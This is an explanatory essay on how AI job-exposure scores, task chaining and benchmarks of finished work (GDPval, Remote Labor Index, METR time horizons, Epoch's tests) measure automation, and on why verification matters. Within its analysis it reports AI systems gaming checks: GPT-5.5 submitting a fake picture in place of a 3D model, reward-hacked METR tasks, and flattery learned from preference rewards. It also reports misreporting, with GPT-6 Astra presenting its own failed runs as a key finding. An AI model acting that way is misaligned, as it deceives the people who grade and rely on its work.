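One problem is that raters disagree about the same tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same tasks and the 2023 rubric. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement fell as low as 57%. Yin reports in an article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model.

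Scores do not always differ so widely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric, about reinforcement learning, and three newer models gave similar average scores of 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the 2023 scores, but without physical tasks the correlation fell to about 0.4. Both measures therefore show that desk work is more exposed than physical work, but they match much less closely on which desk work is more exposed.

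Better raters would not settle how much E2 should count. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, combined the ratings of seven models and adjusted them to match observed use of Claude. By their index, fewer workers were exposed than by the 2023 scores when E2 counted half, and more when E2 counted for nothing. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right weight, because the weight represents how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet.

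How much can be automated also depends on the country. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to judge whether existing technology of any kind, not just AI, could feasibly take over a meaningful part of each task in 124 countries. The share of tasks that met this test ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. The list of tasks was the same for every country, but countries differ in their machinery, digital records and connected systems. For example, a program that checks invoices is of little use to a firm that keeps them on paper.

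### Five steps and one check

Even a list of automatable tasks that everyone accepted would not determine how much work machines take over, because whether one step is worth automating can depend on the others. Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person ten minutes. AI can do steps 2, 3 and 4, but a person has to check the results.

| Step | Minutes for a person to do it | Minutes to check AI's work | Each step judged singly | Steps 2–4 as one chain |
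|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 | AI, no separate check |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 10 (stays human) | AI, no separate check |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 | AI, then one 12-minute check |
| 5 | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | | 42 | 32 |

When each step is judged on its own, the person keeps step 3, because checking AI's work would take longer than doing the step. But if AI runs steps 2 to 4 without stopping, the person checks only the final result. Step 3 is then automated even though AI has no advantage in it.

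Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, develop the general theory. In their model, AI sometimes fails, and the person has it try again until the check succeeds. The expected time for a chain is

time for one check / (chance of success at step 2 × chance at step 3 × chance at step 4)

If AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, the chance that all three succeed is about 73%. The 12-minute check takes 16.5 minutes on average, and the whole job takes about 36 minutes with the chain and 43 without it. At 75% per step, the job takes 48 minutes with the chain and 46 without it. The two methods take equally long at about 78%. A small improvement in AI that crosses this threshold moves step 3 from the person to the machine, but a similar improvement from 70% to 72% does not.

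Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example. AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and a person could do that step quickly. Yet chaining all three steps takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 when each step goes to whichever of the two, AI or person, would take less time on that step alone. The chain is worthwhile mainly because it saves the person a first step that would take 25 units.

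The order of the steps also affects how much of a job is automated, even when the list of tasks stays the same. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest method uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the fastest method uses AI for both and takes about 24.

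Data on how people use Claude show some sign of this. Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people give to AI come in longer runs than chance would produce, though the average run was only 1.45 steps in O\*NET occupations. A task next to one done with AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI than an otherwise similar task without such a neighbour. But O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model infer the order. They confirmed the longer runs, but not the effect of neighbours, in business processes whose order practitioners had recorded.

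### When one weak step spoils the rest

When a chain of steps has a reliable check, a failed step can be retried and only time is lost. In other work, one failed step can spoil the whole result. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who gets most of a recipe right and a drummer who usually keeps time. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the type of seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), Autor draws from the model the hopeful conclusion that when machines make some steps in a process more reliable, the steps still done by people become more valuable.

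Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can move the time they save to the tasks they still do. Suppose a consultant researches a question and then presents the answer. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the work is the two qualities multiplied. With eight hours, the consultant does best by spending four on each task, for a value of 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does the research at quality 4, the consultant can spend all eight hours on the presentation, and the value doubles to 4 × 8 = 32. If the machine's research has a quality of only 1, the value falls to 1 × 8 = 8, even though the consultant still spends all eight hours on the presentation.

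Now suppose that a second machine can present at quality 4, as well as the consultant did at first. Both tasks would then be listed as automatable. But handing over the presentation too would cut the value from 32 back to 16, so the firm would do it only if the consultant's pay exceeded the loss. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores which add up separate tasks overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another like this. In the five-step job, adding up separate tasks understated displacement, because it left step 3 with a person.

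### Steps that disappear and steps that move

Demirer and colleagues hold the set of steps fixed, but people who redesign a job can remove a step altogether. A shop that stops accepting cash no longer needs anyone to count the till. This change does not require a machine that can handle coins, and a score for "count the cash" would not have predicted it. Suppose step 5 of the five-step job is filing a paper copy, which AI cannot do. If the office stops keeping paper, the job falls from 32 minutes to 22, and that step no longer provides work for anyone. As Lund and colleagues point out, scores based on a fixed list of tasks cannot capture changes like this.

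Automation can also look more complete than it is. An eighteenth-century chess machine called the Mechanical Turk beat many opponents because a human player was hiding inside. Today's AI systems depend on people too, including data workers who label examples and rate answers. Lund and colleagues note that companies often send this work to poorer countries and that O\*NET has no separate category for it. Suppose an American insurer replaces ten clerks with a program, and people abroad correct the forms that the program misreads. The clerks' tasks would look automated on the American list, which would leave out the correction work.

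In other cases the customer does the work. At a supermarket self-checkout, shoppers scan the goods themselves, and the till adds up the prices as it did before. The supermarket needs fewer cashiers, although no machine has taken over the scanning.

Moving work to customers can even increase the total human time a job takes. Suppose the firm with the five-step job skips the 12-minute check and lets customers find the mistakes. Its employee now spends 20 minutes on each job instead of the original 50, so the firm records a 60% time saving. If a customer then spends 35 minutes finding the errors and getting them corrected, the job takes 55 minutes of human time, more than before anyone used AI. Counting only the employee's tasks exaggerates how much work the machine has replaced.

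### Does exposure predict use and employment?

Exposure scores predict moderately well where people use AI. Demirer and colleagues compared the 2023 scores with records of Claude use. When an occupation's exposure score was one standard deviation higher, the share of its tasks done with AI was 0.39 to 0.49 standard deviations higher. For documented business processes, the figure was 0.28 to 0.42.

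Among documented processes with the same level of exposure, those whose exposed steps were one standard deviation more scattered had 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use. The researchers found no clear pattern like this in O\*NET occupations, perhaps because a language model had to work out the order of the tasks. All these results are associations, so they do not show that exposure or the arrangement of steps caused the AI use.

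The link between exposure scores and use is weaker for single tasks than for broad activities. Garg and colleagues tested whether Claude users do relatively more of an activity in countries where its exposure score is higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 0.19 standard deviations more use for broad activities, but only about 0.02 for single tasks.

Records of use are also incomplete. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match showed any use in Anthropic's measure. People may use a different AI product for the other tasks, or may not have started using AI for them. Anthropic's measure also counts a task only if its 2023 score was at least one half, so some agreement between the measure and the 2023 scores is built in.

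Predicting employment is harder. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of a task and a change in employment as separate stages. A firm may stop at any of them. It may buy a system but never give it the task, or give it the task and keep the worker for something else.

Some studies do find job losses. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) report that Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using American payroll records, found that employment fell by up to 13% among early- to mid-career workers in the occupations most exposed to full automation. Demirci and colleagues found that freelance job postings in writing and programming dropped by about 21%. Lund and colleagues cite a larger estimate by Dominski and Lee, in which a ten-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall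 in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points.

Others doubt that AI is the main cause of the decline in entry-level jobs. Steele and Cruz report that Lambert and Schindler examined job postings and new hires in four countries from 2017 to 2025 and concluded that remote work explains the decline better. Remote work makes junior staff more expensive to train, and it spread slightly earlier than generative AI. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with (the correlation was 0.7).

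The choice of score can also change the answer. When Yin and colleagues used different models' ratings to estimate the effect of exposure on employment in American counties, the result ranged from a statistically significant fall to an insignificant rise. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues found no single score that predicted unemployment risk well. A combination of five sets of scores did better, but on its own it explained only 29.8% of the variation between occupations.

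Kharazian and colleagues followed nearly 22,000 firms, and Steele and Cruz report that those spending the most on AI had 10.2% more employees two years after they began. Much of the growth was in entry-level roles. But the heaviest spenders paid an average of only $33 per employee a month, so Steele and Cruz reasonably doubt that AI caused such a large increase. Firms that were already expanding may have been more willing to buy new software.

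The loss of freelance work is easier to connect to exposure than the changes in ordinary jobs. Freelancers are often hired to make a single product, such as an article or a short program, so the exposure score for that task is nearly a score for the whole job. Employees such as radiologists usually have other duties.

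## What can AI systems finish today, and what limits them?

Freelance work is also a good test of what AI can finish, because a client either accepts the product or doesn't. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, use this standard in their Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents complete projects from the freelance site Upwork. In July 2026 the best agent produced acceptable work on about one in six projects. Other measures give very different impressions of how much AI can do.

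### Four measures of finished work

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compare an AI's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gives models work that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by hand.

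| Measure | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts find the AI's work as good as a professional's, or better | GPT-5.2: about 71% of tasks (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work | Claude Fable 5: 16.1% of projects (July 2026) |
| Time horizon | On most tasks, the work passes an automatic check | GPT-6 Astra: tasks of about one working week (November 2026) |
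| Epoch AI's own tasks | The work meets every requirement for an employee | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% of requirements on average, but no task passed (November 2026) |

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took professionals 11.5 hours. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in October 2025. In July, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%. Fable 5 did much better. American export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but its rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. Some of its lead may come from its larger budget, since CAIS allowed it $150 per project and the others $50.

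METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of one working week would grow to four in about seven months.

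Any one horizon estimate is much less certain than the trend. METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the new version are also estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

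*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon but leaves the rate of growth the same.

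Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why do the measures disagree?

One reason is the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while many projects in the Remote Labor Index require an agent to use professional design software. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern doesn't hold for the index's freelance projects. METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore have a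 one-week horizon in programming and still fail most design projects that take a person 11 hours.

Researchers also disagree about which fields to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. They excluded government and real estate. This is a sensible way to compare the best models, but it would not help an estate agent who wants to know whether AI can do their job.

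Grading standards differ as well. If a report meets eight of its ten requirements, it scores 80% on a checklist, but a client who needs all ten will reject it. The best models in Epoch's October test scored 65%, but Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. They add that models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. GDPval is more lenient because it counts work that ties with a professional's as a success, even if both have flaws.

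*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But such tests can leave out tasks that models already do well. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates such chart-making in its own work.

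The third reason is context. METR gives people and AI agents the same written instructions and measures human completion times using skilled contractors who are new to the project. An employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in 20 minutes. That employee also relies on past conversations and unwritten habits, which an AI system may have no information about.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate how much difference this makes. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time would have taken a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam inferred the models' METR horizons from other benchmarks, and some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible.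 But these problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI also found its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

### How often is the answer right?

A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs. Suppose a model has even odds on eight-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on two-hour tasks. It would succeed 99 times in 100 only on tasks of about five minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

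An average can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it never completes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks with mixed results, and only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

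Asking each question once can hide this kind of inconsistency. Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions, five times each. The model always answers 85 correctly and has an 80% chance of answering each of the other 15 correctly each time. It averages 97% on a single try, but it gets only about 90 questions right all five times. Someone who asked each question once would see about three errors and could easily miss that the model was unreliable on 15 questions.

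### From what people can specify to what they can check

In 2025 two AI researchers proposed that AI had changed which tasks are easy to automate. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that ordinary software easily automates what people can specify, while AI easily automates what they can verify. Jason Wei, who had led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, called a similar idea "verifier's law". It holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei thought checking works best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when the check is quick, is rarely wrong, can handle many attempts at once and can show which of two solutions is better.

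People can apply this criterion before anyone has built the machine, which they can't do with "routinisable". It also explains why tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than it used to be. People can't say how they recognise a scrawled 7, but they can easily tell whether a machine has read it correctly.

Checks matter because they determine which attempts reinforcement learning rewards. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10 out of 1,000 attempts. A perfect check rewards only those ten, and training makes the method they used more likely. Suppose instead that the check also passes 5% of the 990 failures, or about 50. If those failures pass for unrelated reasons, training can still favour the right method, because it passes every time and any particular wrong method rarely does. But if all 50 use the same trick, the trick also passes every time, and it starts out five times as common as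 the right method.

The same check does much less harm on an easier problem. If the model succeeds in half of its attempts, the check passes 500 successes and only 25 failures. So harder problems need more accurate checks, at least if the failures that pass have something in common.

Mathematics has unusually good checks. The proof checker Lean can reject a proof for a single false step, and it can apply the same standard to thousands of attempts, however confidently they are written. This probably helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, though Lean can also accept a proof of an unimportant statement.

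### Research without a reliable check

Research requires judgements that no program can check in this way. In METR's November update, models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models' designs a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks like this, so it is hard to say how fast this ability is growing.

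*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. The agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

Even a measurable goal may not be enough for an AI system to finish a task on its own. Suppose a model is scored on how much it improves a method of training AI. If each idea needs an expensive experiment, the model can't try a million of them, as a program searching for a proof might. The model could also overstate the result in its write-up, so a person still has to judge whether the write-up describes the measured gain fairly.

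An error GPT-6 Astra made in one of Epoch's work tasks shows why this judgement is difficult. Hong and colleagues asked it to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the models' token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The numbers were accurate and the finding had data behind it, so a grader with a checklist might well have approved the report. To recognise the mistake, someone had to ask why the runs had failed.

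These weaknesses have not stopped AI from speeding up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully assess the conclusion. If the finding is right, a likely explanation is that people still choose many of the questions and judge the answers, while AI does much of the work in between. AI's weak judgement would then limit its independent work more than its ability to help researchers.

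### When passing the check is easier than doing the task

How a system's work is checked matters to both claims about machines. A check specifies what counts as success. If passing it is easier than doing the task, a system can learn to pass it without doing what its designers intended. This gap between specification and intention also limits automation, because the system can produce work that scores well but is useless.

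In one 3D modelling project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished object. According to 新智元, a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. If a company trained a system by grading the pictures, it would reward fake pictures as much as real ones. The system might become excellent at making pictures of objects but no better at modelling them.

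Fakes also make genuine work less useful, because someone has to tell them apart. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 freelance projects, each of which would take a person 11.5 hours, and 16 of the results are acceptable. The company saves 16 × 11.5 = 184 hours. If each result takes one hour longer to check than a freelancer's would, the extra checking takes 100 hours and the agent is worth using. If reviewers have to open every file to look for fakes, and this adds two hours per result instead of one, the extra checking takes 200 hours and the company loses time, even though the same number of results are acceptable.

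Even tasks with automatic checks need some human supervision. METR changed or removed some of its earlier tasks because they were easy to reward-hack. It also uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, and agents did substantially worse when METR had people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

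Companies can sometimes narrow this gap by improving the check, for example by inspecting the 3D model as well as the picture. But each time, someone first has to notice what the old check missed, just as the designer of the two-weight model had to notice that its two features could differ. This is harder when people don't know what a bad result will look like.

### Abilities that improved without exact checks

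AI can learn some tasks even when people cannot check the results reliably and easily, contrary to a strong version of the verifiability proposal. For example, language models write letters of complaint and give advice about difficult colleagues, though there is no reliable test of either. They learned much of this by predicting text that people had written, so a large supply of examples took the place of checking each answer.

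Developers then improved such answers with weaker checks. People may not be able to score a letter exactly, but they can usually say which of two letters they prefer. Developers can train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions as a reward. This makes answers more helpful, but people can also prefer an answer because it is confident or flattering, so a model can earn a higher reward by learning to flatter without giving better advice.

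AI systems have continued to improve at work that has no exact check. In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals on just under half of the tasks. A few months later, GPT-5.2 did so on about 71%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this improvement came from better checks in training and how much from skills that carried over from programming and mathematics. Either way, a task can become automatable before anyone has found an exact way to check it.

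The strong version needs a check of the task itself. Correctly predicting the next word of a letter doesn't show that the letter will get anyone a refund. A defender could reply that next-word prediction has a check too, since the real text shows whether the prediction was right. That is true, but every trained system learned from some signal. If any signal counts as a check, nothing a machine learns could count against the proposal, and it becomes another tautology.

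Karpathy and Wei made the weaker claim that checking makes automation *easier*, and the evidence supports this. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. When they gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, it still crammed too much information into its chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. But models might also do better at coding because it has a huge supply of written examples, and because AI companies have strong reasons to concentrate on it, since they use it themselves.

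### Can AI do the checking?

If AI could check work reliably, far more tasks would be verifiable. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that staff at leading AI companies increasingly use AI to write tests for their code and to check the code.

The Remote Labor Index gives evidence for and against using AI to check work. In the July round, a second agent reviewed the first agent's work. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back when it found problems. CAIS believes this helped turn extra spending into better work, which suggests that an AI check can be useful even when no exact check exists.

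But CAIS also tested whether AI could replace the human graders and found that it could not. The AI graders, which CAIS had adjusted to agree with human grades of older models, overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly 3 and Opus 4.8 by about 2.5. They ranked the models in roughly the right order, so they might help a developer choose between two systems, but they would be a poor guide to whether a client should pay for the work. Grading a project often requires opening it in professional software and examining it as a client would, which is the kind of work today's agents do worst. In Epoch's November test, Hong also found that models ranked their own work above better work by people.

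An AI critic is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the system it checks. Suppose a worker makes a serious error in 20% of projects and a critic overlooks 20% of serious errors. If the critic's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's, 4% of projects go out with a serious error. If the critic overlooks every error the worker makes, the figure stays at 20%, and the company may trust the work more because it has passed a review. Two copies of one model are more likely to share blind spots than a model and a person.

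Using a critic's verdict as a training reward is riskier than using the critic to review finished work. If the critic misses a fake picture during a review, one bad project gets through. If its verdict is the reward, training makes fake pictures more common, including kinds that rarely appeared in its developers' tests.

AI can also help people replace a weak check with a better one, for example by rewriting a mathematical argument in Lean. But few tasks outside mathematics and programming allow such an exact translation. A company might ask for "a staff rota that people will be happy with" and have AI turn this into tests for rest days, maximum hours and fair shares of night shifts. A program could check every rota against those tests, but only the staff could say whether the tests left out what bothered them about the old rota.
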